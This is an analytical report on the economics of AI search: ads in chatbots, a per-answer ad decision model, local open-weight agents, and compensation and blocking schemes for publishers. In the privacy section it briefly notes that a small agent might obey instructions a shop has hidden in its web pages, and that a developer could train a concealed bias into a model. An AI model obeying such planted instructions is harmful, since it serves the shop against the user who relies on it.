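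Ads would reduce the required share substantially only if they earned much more than they do now. ChatGPT's ads bring in about 21 cents a month per weekly user. Subtracting that from a free user's cost lowers the 48% in the first row only to 47%. If free users brought in the $9 a month that Google earns from the example user, their revenue would exceed their cost and nobody would need to subscribe.

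### When people can choose a free plan with ads

A free plan with ads may also draw people away from paying. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla asked 306 Americans to imagine that ChatGPT was introducing new plans. Some chose between two plans and others among three:

| Plan | Two plans offered | Three plans offered |
|---|---|---|
| Free, with an older model and more limits | 66.3% | 18.2% |
| Free, with ads and the latest model | – | 70.2% |
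| $20 a month, with no ads and the latest model | 33.7% | 11.6% |

Adding the plan with ads cut the share of people who chose to pay by about two-thirds. Only 33 existing subscribers saw all three plans, and more than half of them preferred the one with ads.

Rosendo-Rios and Shukla attribute this to the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose a middle option over two extremes. A simpler explanation is that the plan with ads was a bargain, since it offered the latest model for free. The choices were also hypothetical. A third of the people offered two plans said they would pay $20 a month, but only 16% of the whole sample paid for any chatbot.

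A second experiment added a $10 plan with fewer ads, and its 302 American participants rated each plan instead of choosing one. Free users rated the two free plans about equally, at 53 and 55, and the $20 plan at 38. Existing subscribers rated the $20 plan at 72 and the free plan with ads at 40. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla conclude that a second plan with ads keeps subscribers from downgrading. But the change from choosing to rating could also explain why the two experiments' results differed, and only 45 subscribers gave ratings.

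The $10 plan got the lowest overall rating, 35. This is discouraging for plans like ChatGPT Go, whose subscribers pay and still see ads, although Go is a little cheaper and people in poorer countries may judge it differently.

Two further experiments, with British participants, tested the format, length and timing of ads. Whether an ad was text, image or video made no clear difference to how people rated the search experience, but the "video" was a still picture. When people had to watch an ad before getting each answer, they rated the experience higher with 30-second ads than with 6-second ones (2.46 against 2.16). When the ads came before or after the whole set of searches, they rated it much higher with the short ads (2.85 against 1.94). The highest-rated arrangement was a short ad that didn't interrupt the searches, so the results give little support for longer ads.

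### Anthropic's decision to do without ads

In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of ads and that the company would rely on subscriptions and business contracts instead. It argued that people often discuss personal matters with Claude, and that advertising would give the company a reason to prolong conversations or steer them towards a purchase.

The argument about incentives is sound but incomplete. Staying ad-free also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users to support. Having no ads also helps it attract customers, and that month it bought Super Bowl commercials criticizing the ads in ChatGPT.

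### A rule for when to show an ad

A company can also decide question by question. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a company that answers a free user's questions and chooses each time whether to include an ad. It earns the most in the long run by including the ad only if:

A + β × F(ad) ≥ β × F(no ad)

A is the expected ad revenue from this answer, which is the chance that the user reads it multiplied by what the ad earns if they do. F is what the company expects to earn from the user after this answer, including from any later subscription, taking into account the chance that they stay. The discount factor β is below 1 because money earned later is worth less than money earned now.

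F depends on the user's history. Each ad-free answer the user reads adds to their good experience with the service, which makes them more likely to stay, and they subscribe once that experience passes a certain point. Each answer with an ad adds to their exposure to ads, which makes them more likely to leave but also lowers the amount of good experience they need before subscribing, because some people pay to get rid of ads.

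In an example with invented numbers, a user asks about ski insurance. The ad earns 10 cents if the user reads the answer, which happens 90% of the time, and β is 0.95.

| | With the ad | Without the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ad revenue now | 9.0 cents | 0 |
| Inference cost now | −3.4 cents | −3.4 cents |
| Chance that the user stays | 96% | 98% |
| Value of a user who stays | $5.00 | $5.10 |
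| Discounted future value | $4.56 | $4.75 |
| Total | $4.62 | $4.71 |

The ad brings in 9 cents now and costs 18.8 cents in future value, so the company should leave it out. An ad with expected revenue of 20 cents would be worth showing to the same user. If the original ad did half as much damage, leaving 97% of users at $5.05 each, the future loss would be 9.5 cents, only slightly more than the ad brings in. The decision therefore depends on small changes in behavior that a company could measure only with very many users.

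The inference cost doesn't affect the immediate choice, because it is the same with or without ads, but it does affect the value of a user who stays. Every question from a user on the free plan costs the company money, so if that user is close to subscribing, a higher cost strengthens the case for the ad-free answer that would persuade them. A higher cost of serving subscribers weakens that case. If a user will never subscribe and brings in less from ads than their answers cost, the company loses money for as long as they stay, so it has no financial reason to spare them the ads.

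Zhang and colleagues' rule generally favors showing ads on questions that earn a lot and to people who don't mind ads. A company following it might put an ad under the insurance question but not under the one about the Thirty Years' War.

### Why competition might favor answers without ads

Zhang and colleagues argue that stronger competition should reduce the number of ads. One reason is that an ad earns nothing if the user takes the question to a rival. If an ad earns 10 cents when the user reads the answer, and the chance of that falls from 90% to 80%, the expected revenue falls from 9 cents to 8.

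They also argue that good experiences become more valuable when users are harder to keep, which would increase the future advantage of ad-free answers. Their proof assumes this, and the opposite can happen, because a company that expects to lose its users soon has more reason to take the ad revenue now. Suppose better rivals halve the value of a user who stays, to $2.50 with the ad and $2.55 without. The future advantage of the ad-free answer then falls from 18.8 cents to 9.4. It still comes out ahead, but by 1.4 cents instead of 9.8.

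In the main version of the model, subscribers also never cancel or switch to a competitor. In practice, a ChatGPT subscriber can cancel and pay for Claude the next month. Zhang and colleagues show that their approach still works if subscribers can cancel, but they don't model how rival companies would respond to each other's ads and prices.

### What the simulations were based on

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on simulated users, whose behavior came from formulas and random numbers instead of records of real people. The main simulation had 500 users over 20 periods. They then simulated 300 users under different market conditions and repeated each case five times. The scores below are average total earnings in arbitrary units.

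| Simulated market | Best policy | Always ads | Never ads | Ad-free answers under best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less profitable questions | 7.22 | 0.82 | 7.04 | 92% |
| More profitable questions | 3.85 | 1.83 | 2.34 | 87% |
| Low inference cost | 8.16 | 1.36 | 7.30 | 93% |
| High inference cost | 5.13 | 1.36 | 3.62 | 64% |
| Weaker competition | 6.03 | 1.35 | 4.97 | 86% |
| Stronger competition | 5.20 | 1.34 | 4.16 | 84% |

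Showing ads every time did worst in all of these markets, but several assumptions make that almost inevitable. Only ad-free answers add to the experience that leads users to subscribe, so even an excellent answer with a small labeled ad below it adds nothing. Users who leave never return, so each departure costs the company all later revenue from that user. The simulation also counts a subscriber's payments forever, but counts ad revenue for only 20 periods.

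The simulation also applies the inference cost only to ad-free answers, although the theory applies it to answers with ads too. As a result, the "always ads" score is 1.36 whether the cost of computing is low or high. This also helps explain why the best policy shows more ads when the cost rises. The best policy gave slightly fewer ad-free answers when rivals were stronger (84%) than when they were weaker (86%). This small gap may only reflect which users were left, but it gives no support to the claim that competition drives out ads.

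The theory is more useful than these scores because it identifies what a company would have to measure: how much one more ad changes the chance that a user stays and the chance that they eventually pay. Zhang and colleagues describe how to estimate both from a company's own records, if similar users sometimes get an ad and sometimes don't. OpenAI could create those conditions by withholding ads from a random group of free users for several months. Comparing users who turn ads off with those who leave them on would not be enough, since the first group gets fewer daily messages in return and probably disliked ads more to begin with.

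## Agents that run on the user's own computer

A local agent uses an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters. The user downloads the model, which then searches, reads and summarizes on the user's own computer. Because no company sells the answers, no company has a reason to steer them for advertisers or to skimp on them because the user pays a flat fee.

### The parts of a local agent

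A local agent needs a model, a program that directs it, a source of search results and something that opens web pages. One suitable model is Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. According to Qwen, Alibaba's research lab, the model has 27 billion parameters and can work with 262,144 tokens at once, or about 130 web pages. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running a compressed 17-gigabyte version on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory and on a small Nvidia desktop computer.

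The model can only write text. If it writes a request to search for "ski insurance closed slopes", the program directing it has to send the query, add the results to the conversation and run the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan et al., 2026) used a program called Hermes to do this. Its agent got the top ten Google results from a service called Serper and the text of each page from another called Jina. The user's own browser could fetch the page text instead of Jina, but nothing on a home computer can replace Google's index.

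### How well small models search

BrowseComp is a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Chen and colleagues trained two open-weight models for this kind of search and released them in November 2026. *Glasseek* (2026) gives scores for two others from October.

| Model | Parameters | Where it can run | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasseeker-4B | 4 billion | Laptop | 49.0% |
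| Glasseeker-9B | 9 billion | Laptop | 61.6% |
| Bathys 9B | 9 billion | Laptop | 66.5% |
| Bathys 27B | 27 billion | Laptop or desktop with a lot of memory | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not published | OpenAI's servers | 84.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not published | Anthropic's servers | 84.7% |

Small models have improved quickly. *LiteResearcher* (April 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 19.6% on BrowseComp. Six months later, the smallest model in the table scored more than twice that. LiteResearcher's own 4-billion-parameter model scored 71.3% on GAIA-Text, a broader test for AI assistants, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's 71.2%.

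The table probably makes Bathys 27B look closer to the hosted models than it is. Chen and colleagues had it check its own work and try again if the check failed. Without this step, it scored 75.5% on a sample of 200 questions. The hosted models' scores come from other reports and were obtained with different search tools. The table also omits newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker Qualcomm made a fairer comparison in *CORE*. They gave Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same search tool and the same fixed collections of documents.

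| Documents searched | Questions | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 web pages | 830 | 87.1% | 94.9% |
| 6 million Wikipedia articles | 232 | 34.1% | 51.3% |
| 553 million web documents | 57 | 35.1% | 68.4% |

On the largest collection, Qwen3.8-27B answered 20 of the 57 questions and GPT-5.4 answered 39. The questions differed between collections, so collection size alone may not explain why the gap grew. GPT-5.4 also searched more, making 27 calls per question on the largest collection compared with Qwen's 12. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight model of similar size to Qwen but trained specifically for search, made 32 calls per question and answered 26 questions. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from Qwen stopping its searches too early.

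Most of the example user's questions are much easier than these. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on an index of general ability from the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, according to *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026). It should therefore explain the Thirty Years' War about as well as a cheap hosted model, although compressing it to fit on a laptop may make it somewhat less accurate.

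### What the example user would pay

Luna's 200 answers cost $6.76 a month, of which $6.00 pays for search calls. A local model saves only the other 76 cents, and the user must then pay for electricity and perhaps a better computer.

Willison's computers generated 15 to 30 tokens a second. At 20 tokens a second, generating 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer takes about two minutes, and reading the eight pages might take another minute. If the computer draws 150 watts for those three minutes, 200 answers use 1.5 kilowatt-hours, which cost 30 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

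The table spreads the price of the hardware over four years. The $1,000 is an assumed extra cost for a computer with enough memory, and the $4,000 is an assumed price for a separate machine.

| Monthly cost | Luna, hosted | Local, computer already owned | Local, $1,000 extra | Local, $4,000 machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search calls | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Model | $0.76 | – | – | – |
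| Electricity | – | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Hardware | – | – | $20.83 | $83.33 |
| Total | $6.76 | $6.30 | $27.13 | $89.63 |

Someone who already owns a suitable computer saves 46 cents a month. At that rate, recovering an extra $1,000 spent on hardware would take about 180 years. It would take about three years if the local model replaced Fable 5.2 on every question, but the answers would be worse. Few people would buy such a computer only for searching, though. If searching made up a tenth of the computer's use, the share of the $1,000 spent on searching would be about $2 a month.

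The $6.00 search bill is the least certain part of the cost because it is based on OpenAI's price for searches by its own models. Google's free monthly queries also come with its hosted models. A local agent has to buy results from an independent service, which may charge more or less.

For hard questions, the wait may matter more than the money. In the 200-question sample, Bathys 27B averaged 47 rounds of writing and tool use per question. If it wrote 300 tokens in each round, it would need about 12 minutes to write them all at 20 tokens a second, plus time to read the pages. Luna, which Willison lists at 184 tokens a second, would write the same amount in just over a minute.

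### Removing the ads

A local agent can remove any ads it finds because the user controls the program that directs the model. If the agent opens Google's results page in a browser, the program can delete everything marked "Sponsored", including ads inside an AI Overview, before the model reads the page. The user then sees only the model's summary.

Ordinary ad blockers compare web addresses and parts of a page with lists of known ads. A model can also judge what the text means, so it could leave out a paragraph that an insurer paid for in the ski magazine's comparison, or warn that the magazine earns a commission on the policy it ranks first. But it can miss unlabeled paid text, as a person can.

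Online shops also lose ad income this way, because many sell the top places in their own search results. Adpulp's *How are you currently factoring for AI shopping assistants* quotes Perplexity's claim that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with". EMARKETER warns that if agents take over choosing and buying products, advertisers on Amazon would lose direct access to shoppers who are ready to buy.

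### Privacy, loyalty and effort

A local agent keeps its conversation with the user on the user's computer, but it sends its searches over the internet. The holidaymaker can tell the agent about a heart condition without telling an AI company, but a search for "ski insurance after heart attack" still reveals it to the search service. Each website the agent visits also receives the user's internet address.

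People who can't run an open-weight model themselves can choose a company that hosts it and keeps no customer data. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that they have this choice because any company may host such a model. They then have to trust the company's promise instead of relying on their own hardware.

A downloaded model doesn't change until the user replaces it, so no company can quietly retrain it to favor Alder's policies. Researchers can also test an identical copy for bias with thousands of insurance questions, which is much harder to do with ChatGPT. But a developer could train a bias into the model before releasing it, and this would be hard to notice from the published parameters. The search engine still decides which ten pages come first, and a small model might follow instructions to agents that a shop has hidden in its pages.

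Setting up a local agent takes some skill. LM Studio, the program Willison used to run Qwen3.8-27B, limited it by default to 8,192 tokens, about half of what eight web pages need. The model was also set to reason at great length, so it took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, compared with just over two minutes with reasoning turned off. The user must also install a program to direct the model and open an account with a search service. Many people wouldn't change a browser setting to use Neeva, so local agents will probably remain a hobby until someone sells them ready to use.

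### An index and pages that nobody pays for

Small models depend heavily on search. In Vuong and colleagues' test on 100,000 web pages, Tongyi DeepResearch answered 80.1% of the questions with search and 4.6% without it. A copy of Wikipedia stored on the user's computer would be enough for questions about the Thirty Years' War, but it would not contain today's price for ski insurance.

The $6.00 for search calls helps pay for an index only if it reaches the company that runs the index, and none of it goes to publishers. Agarwal and Sen measured 0.62 organic clicks per search with AI Overviews hidden. At that rate, the example user's 200 searches would send publishers 124 visits a month. If each visit is worth just under 2 cents in ads, the user's switch to a local agent costs publishers a little over $2 a month and costs an ad-funded search engine $9.

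One such user makes no difference, but a hundred million would cost publishers about $2.6 billion a year. A publisher can negotiate with or sue OpenAI, but not millions of individuals, so it would have to charge or block each agent as it arrives.

### How websites keep agents out

A website can list unwelcome programs in a file called robots.txt, but this only works on programs that obey it. Many sites also look for suspicious behavior, such as opening dozens of pages a minute, and show a puzzle or an error message to visitors who behave this way. By late 2025 Amazon had taken steps to shut out agents from Google, Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents*. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) reports that Amazon blocked more of OpenAI's crawlers that November.

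A local agent is harder to detect because it can use an ordinary browser and a home internet connection. The example user's 600 search calls a month come to 20 a day, only slightly more than the average Kagi member makes by hand. But sites that can't tell agents from people may make everyone log in or solve puzzles.

Google also tries to keep bots off its results pages. In December 2025 it sued SerpApi, which sells copies of those results, alleging that it bypassed Google's technical barriers. If Google managed to shut down such services, many local agents would lose their source of search results.

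### Amazon against Perplexity

The main American case about agents and access is Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser, whose agent can shop from a customer's account. Amazon put up a technical barrier against the agent on 19 August 2025. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

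Perplexity argues that people have a right to "an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", as Payments Dive reports. Amazon compares agents to travel agencies and says they have the same obligations to the businesses they deal with. Its terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

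In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, barred the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from customers' Amazon accounts. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put her order on hold, then overturned it on 4 August.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Because only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, the court found that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. It called the agent "a tool, not a person" and concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't broken the federal anti-hacking law or its Californian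 equivalent.

This reasoning should protect the developer of a fully local agent even more strongly, since none of the developer's servers are involved. It protects the developer of a hosted answer agent less, because that agent uses the developer's servers to fetch pages, and the court said such direct contact could change the result.

Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, but the court considered only two laws, at an early stage of the case, and left open claims based on contracts or other wrongs. It also didn't order Amazon to let agents in, so Amazon can still try to build a better barrier. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic.

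The ruling may also move the legal risk to users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as better precedent than the one it replaced. But in a comment on the article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users instead. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could easily close the accounts of customers who use agents, though suing them would be unpopular.

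On 10 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, and the rest of the case continues in the lower court.

### Device makers as funders

Companies that sell phones and computers could remove much of the effort by including a local agent with the device. Apple, Google and Microsoft already build small models into their products for tasks such as summarizing messages. At the compression Willison used, a 4-billion-parameter model would take up about 2.5 gigabytes and fit on a recent phone, but the 27-billion-parameter model would be too big for most phones.

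Device and chip makers also have an incentive to help pay for free models, because good local models encourage people to buy more memory and faster chips. Qualcomm's work on search agents is consistent with this incentive. For now, users depend on companies such as Alibaba, which pays to train the Qwen models, gives many of them away and sells hosted versions with extra features. Alibaba already reserves some capabilities of its largest model for paying customers, and it could stop releasing new models at any time.

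Search would be the expensive part for a device maker. If a local agent on the device handled all 200 questions, Apple would lose the $3.24 a month it could get from Google for the example user's Safari searches, and might have to pay $6.00 a month for search calls. Together, these would come to $9.24 a month, or about $440 over four years, which Apple would have to recover through the price of the device or a subscription.

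Apple could avoid most of the lost income by sending the 40 shopping questions to Google as before. Search calls for the other 160 would cost $4.80 a month, or about $230 over four years. They would cost less if Apple negotiated a lower price or the agent answered simple questions with a single search.

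## Paying publishers for the pages that agents read

The search fees an agent pays don't reach the ski magazine whose policy comparison it reads. If people stop visiting, the magazine has less reason to keep comparing policies, and agents will eventually have less to read.

### How lost visits lead to worse answers

A publisher that lives on advertising can afford a page if:

visits × ad income per visit + payments from AI companies ≥ cost of the page

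Suppose an article would get 40,000 visits a year without AI answers. At 1.75 cents in ads per visit, the article earns $700. If every search that leads to it shows an AI Overview, and the overviews cut clicks by 40%, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, it earns $420. The magazine can still afford the article if it costs $300 a year to write and update, but not if it costs $600.

Suppose the magazine has ideas for 100 such articles, costing $10, $20 and so on up to $1,000. It publishes 70 of them when each earns $700, and 42 when each earns $420. The 28 it drops are the most expensive of the 70, such as those for which someone read forty policies. An agent answering questions about ski insurance can then use only the cheaper articles, so its answers may get worse even as its model improves. The magazine would publish all 28 again if it received another $280 per article.

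AI companies would suffer from this too, but no single company has much reason to prevent it. The $600 article earns $180 less than it costs. If ten AI companies each gained $50 a year from being able to read it, they would gain $500 together, but none would pay the $180 alone, and each would do best if the other nine paid.

The model leaves out people who write for other reasons. Insurers will keep publishing pages about their own policies, so sellers may end up writing a larger share of the web, rather than the web simply shrinking. AI also makes writing cheaper, which helps the magazine but also anyone who wants to fill a site with generated text.

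Payments can make that last problem worse. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a platform that pays its creators when all of them can use generative AI. Whatever the platform pays, some creators use AI in equilibrium, and none strictly prefers to work by hand. AI use also distorts the mix of content unless the AI is perfectly trained. A fund for publishers would face a similar difficulty, even though the open web is not a single platform. The ski magazine would have to share the fund with sites that generate insurance pages by the thousand.

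Publishers may also change what they write to earn credit in AI answers. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models this by representing questions and documents as lists of numbers, and treats the system as stable when no publisher could gain by changing its document. If credit brings money, the rules for earning credit will influence what publishers write.

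### Whether publishers already write less

The clearest decline so far is on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

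The drop in posts on Stack Overflow shows that an AI system can reduce the supply of the text it learns from. Contributors posted less because people took their questions to ChatGPT, which left fewer to answer. Those contributors work for free, so the drop is not evidence that losing ad income reduces the supply.

Evidence from newsrooms suggests otherwise. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, found a moderate fall in traffic to news sites after August 2024 but no sign that AI was replacing editorial jobs. Large publishers added more images and interactive features but did not publish more text. However, publishers may take years to respond to lost traffic, since a magazine can run at a loss for a while before it closes.

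### Flat licenses

The largest known payments to publishers are flat fees. In May 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, for use of its current and archived articles. The *Journal* reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology. In May 2025, *The New York Times* licensed its articles and recipes to Amazon for use in products such as Alexa and for training models. According to the *Journal*, Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year, or a little under 1% of the *Times*'s 2024 revenue.

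A flat license gives the publisher a predictable income, and nobody has to count how often its articles are used. The AI company can use an article a million times for the same price, so the publisher earns no more if the AI product becomes more popular and takes more of its readers.

If OpenAI's license with News Corp ended, News Corp would immediately lose about $50 million a year. OpenAI would lose access to new articles but keep whatever its models had already learned from the old ones.

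These deals also let the two sides settle the question of copyright out of court. News Corp licensed its articles to OpenAI and sued Perplexity, while the *Times* sued OpenAI and licensed its articles to Amazon. Part of each fee probably pays to avoid a lawsuit, so the fee is a poor measure of what the articles add to an answer.

### Shares of subscriptions and ads

Perplexity announced a $5-a-month subscription called Comet Plus in August 2025. Publishers get 80% of the revenue, and Perplexity set aside $42.5 million to start the payments. The publishers' share is $4 per subscriber per month, so about 885,000 people would have to subscribe for a year to supply that much. The company said it would count visits by people, citations in its answers and tasks that its agent carries out on a publisher's site.

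When an AI company shares a service's revenue with publishers, their income depends on how well that service sells. Every publisher loses its share if the company closes the service. The remaining publishers can divide the share of any publisher that leaves.

Sharing ad revenue carries the same risk, as Perplexity also showed. In July 2024, it promised publishers a percentage of the ad revenue from answers that cited them, but it later gave up ads, which left no ad revenue to share. ProRata, a company that sells AI answer tools, offers publishers half of its revenue and divides it according to its software's estimate of how much each one contributed to an answer.

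At current prices, ads in AI answers could not replace publishers' lost income even if AI companies gave publishers all the ad revenue. ChatGPT's ads earn perhaps 0.3 cents per search-like question. When a search's AI Overview is hidden, people make an average of 0.62 organic clicks, which are worth about 1.1 cents to publishers.

### Who gains from each way of dividing a pool

Suppose three publishers share a monthly pool of $10,000, made up of $4 from each of 2,500 subscribers. All the figures below are invented.

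| Publisher | Citations | Visits from the agent | Paid by citations | Paid by visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 6,000 | 300 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Ski magazine | 3,000 | 450 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Fishing-reel guide | 1,000 | 250 | $1,000 | $2,500 |

The newspaper supplies facts that fit in a sentence, so few people click through to it. People do click through to the magazine to see its long table of policies, and anglers visit the guide for its photographs. Paying publishers per visit instead of per citation halves the newspaper's income and more than doubles the guide's.

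Paying by visits also rewards the publishers that need the money least. Suppose that, without the agent, people would have opened one page for every five citations. The newspaper would have had 1,200 visits, so it has lost 900. The magazine has lost 150, and the guide has gained 50. If the pool were meant to make up for lost visits, the newspaper should get about $8,570, the magazine $1,430 and the guide nothing.

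Lost visits are hard to count because they never happened. A company could estimate them by hiding its answers from a random group of users, as Agarwal and Sen did with AI Overviews, but the estimate for a small site would be mostly noise.

Publishers would adapt to whichever rule is used, payment per citation or payment per visit. If citations earn money, a magazine that compares forty policies could split the comparison into forty pages, one for each policy. If visits earn money, it could withhold the figure readers want so that they have to click through. The AI company decides how many sources to cite and usually does the counting itself.

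### Marketplaces

A marketplace spares AI companies from negotiating with each publisher separately. Microsoft opened its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026, having developed it with publishers including Condé Nast, Hearst and USA TODAY Co. Publishers set terms for the use of their articles, and AI companies choose the content they want and pay according to how much they use it. Microsoft itself buys content there for Copilot.

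The chief executive of People Inc., which publishes *People* and *Food & Wine*, called Microsoft's arrangement "a la carte" and his company's flat deal with OpenAI "all-you-can-eat". A marketplace like Microsoft's can pay more than a flat deal for an article that agents use often, but it pays nothing in a month when no agent uses the article.

Either side can leave more easily than under a flat license. A buyer that finds the ski magazine too expensive can use another site's comparison. That keeps prices close to zero for anything several sites offer and favors publishers with unique material, such as their own laboratory test results.

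Google is testing something similar on a small scale, paying publishers whose pages contribute significantly to some of its AI answers, according to *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

### Pay per crawl

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects about a fifth of all websites, began testing pay per crawl in July 2025. Because requests for a page pass through Cloudflare's computers before they reach the site, it can stop a program that hasn't paid. A transaction runs as follows:

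1. An AI company's crawler asks for the ski magazine's comparison.
2. Cloudflare replies with code 402, which means "Payment Required", and the magazine's price.
3. The crawler either gives up or asks again and agrees to the price. It can also name the most it will pay in its first request.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the AI company and passes the money on to the magazine.

The site can also let a crawler in for free or block it. TollBit runs a similar service, in which publishers send AI programs to a separate entrance that charges for access.

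The number of fetches can be a poor measure of how much a page is used. An AI company that stores a magazine's page and uses it in 1,000 answers pays once, while a company that fetches the page again for each answer pays 1,000 times. Per-fetch charges are therefore highest for agents that keep checking pages for the latest prices.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that a group of web companies and publishers launched in September 2025, lets a site ask for a fee for each fetch of a page or for each answer that uses it. The site adds these terms to robots.txt in machine-readable form. Payment per answer is fairer, but the publisher can't see the answers and has to trust the AI company's count. RSL doesn't enforce the terms, so a site still needs a company like Cloudflare to block programs that ignore them.

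### Google Contributor, an earlier attempt

Google once let readers pay for pages in place of advertisers through Google Contributor, which it launched in November 2014. Monthly contributions later ranged from $1.99 to $14.99. When a subscriber opened a participating page, Contributor bid for the ad slots on their behalf in the usual auction. If it won, the subscriber saw a thank-you message or a picture of a cat instead of the ad, and the publisher got the money. If an advertiser bid more, the ad appeared and the subscriber paid nothing for that slot.

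Publishers risked little, because Contributor was just one more bidder for their ad space. Readers were less certain to benefit, since their monthly fee covered a limited number of pages and an ad blocker removed all ads for free. At the ski magazine's ad rates, removing the ads from a page costs about 2.5 cents, so the $6.99 monthly fee that Google introduced in 2016 would have covered about 280 such pages, or nine a day. It would have covered fewer for a well-off reader, whom advertisers pay more to reach.

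Google closed Contributor in January 2017. That June it launched a replacement in which each site set a fixed price per page, but it later closed that version too.

An agent could revive the idea of paying per page, because it can pay as it reads without asking its user to decide each time. But it reads many more pages than a person would. Eight pages at 2.5 cents each cost 20 cents, about six times what a small model's answer costs now.

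The agent doesn't need to pay that much to make up for the lost visits. If an answer replaces one search, publishers lose the 1.1 cents that the search's clicks would have earned, or 0.14 cents a page when spread over eight pages. For the example user's 200 questions, the agent would pay publishers about $2.17 a month, on top of $6.76 for searching and the small model. The total of $8.93 happens to be close to the $9 that the same user brings an ad-funded search engine. The $4 that each Comet Plus subscriber contributes would more than cover the payments to publishers.

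### The payments compared with the lost income

The ski magazine loses about $349 a month to AI Overviews. To replace that money at 0.14 cents a page, it would need about 257,000 paid fetches a month from AI programs, or about 8,600 a day. The TollBit chief executive's figure of tens of thousands a day was probably for much larger publishers.

Any estimate of the worldwide loss from AI Overviews is a guess. In the experiment, they removed about 0.10 clicks per search, averaged over all searches. If that held for all 5 trillion Google searches a year, and half of the lost clicks would have gone to pages with ads, publishers would lose about $4.4 billion a year. At the lowest ad rate that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found, they would lose $2.4 billion. Even that may be too high, because the click data come from Americans on desktop computers and advertising is cheaper in most other countries.

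| Payment | Amount per year | Share of $4.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to News Corp | about $50 million | 1.1% |
| Amazon to *The New York Times* | $20–25 million | about 0.5% |
| Perplexity's Comet Plus fund, if spent in one year | $42.5 million | 1.0% |

AI companies have signed many other deals, so the total is larger. But most of the money goes to a handful of companies, while millions of sites bear the losses. News Corp's $50 million is as much as the ski magazine would earn from 2.9 billion visits.

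The companies that pay publishers are also mostly not the ones that took visits away from them. None of the three in the table runs AI Overviews, which is Google's product. Google could afford to compensate publishers, since $4.4 billion is about 2% of its 2025 search revenue, but it has little reason to do so while it can use their pages for free.

### Blocking programs that don't pay

A publisher can charge AI companies for its pages only if it can block those that don't pay. Most publishers can block OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawlers without disappearing from Google, and since July 2025 Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers. But some AI programs still get in. TollBit, which has a commercial interest in the problem, reported that about 13% of requests from AI programs in the second quarter of 2025 ignored robots.txt.

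Refusing access can also reduce a publisher's traffic. Zhao and Berman found that large news publishers that blocked AI programs lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human visitors, compared with similar publishers that didn't. Blocking may have kept them out of answers that would have sent them readers. But the publishers that blocked may have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed, and the measured loss seems large given how few visitors chatbots sent at the time.

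In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get past websites' blocks. Perplexity denied it and argued that an assistant isn't a crawler when it opens a page to answer a question a user has just asked. If courts and websites accepted that view, pay per crawl would cover the collection of training data but not the visits assistants make in place of human readers.

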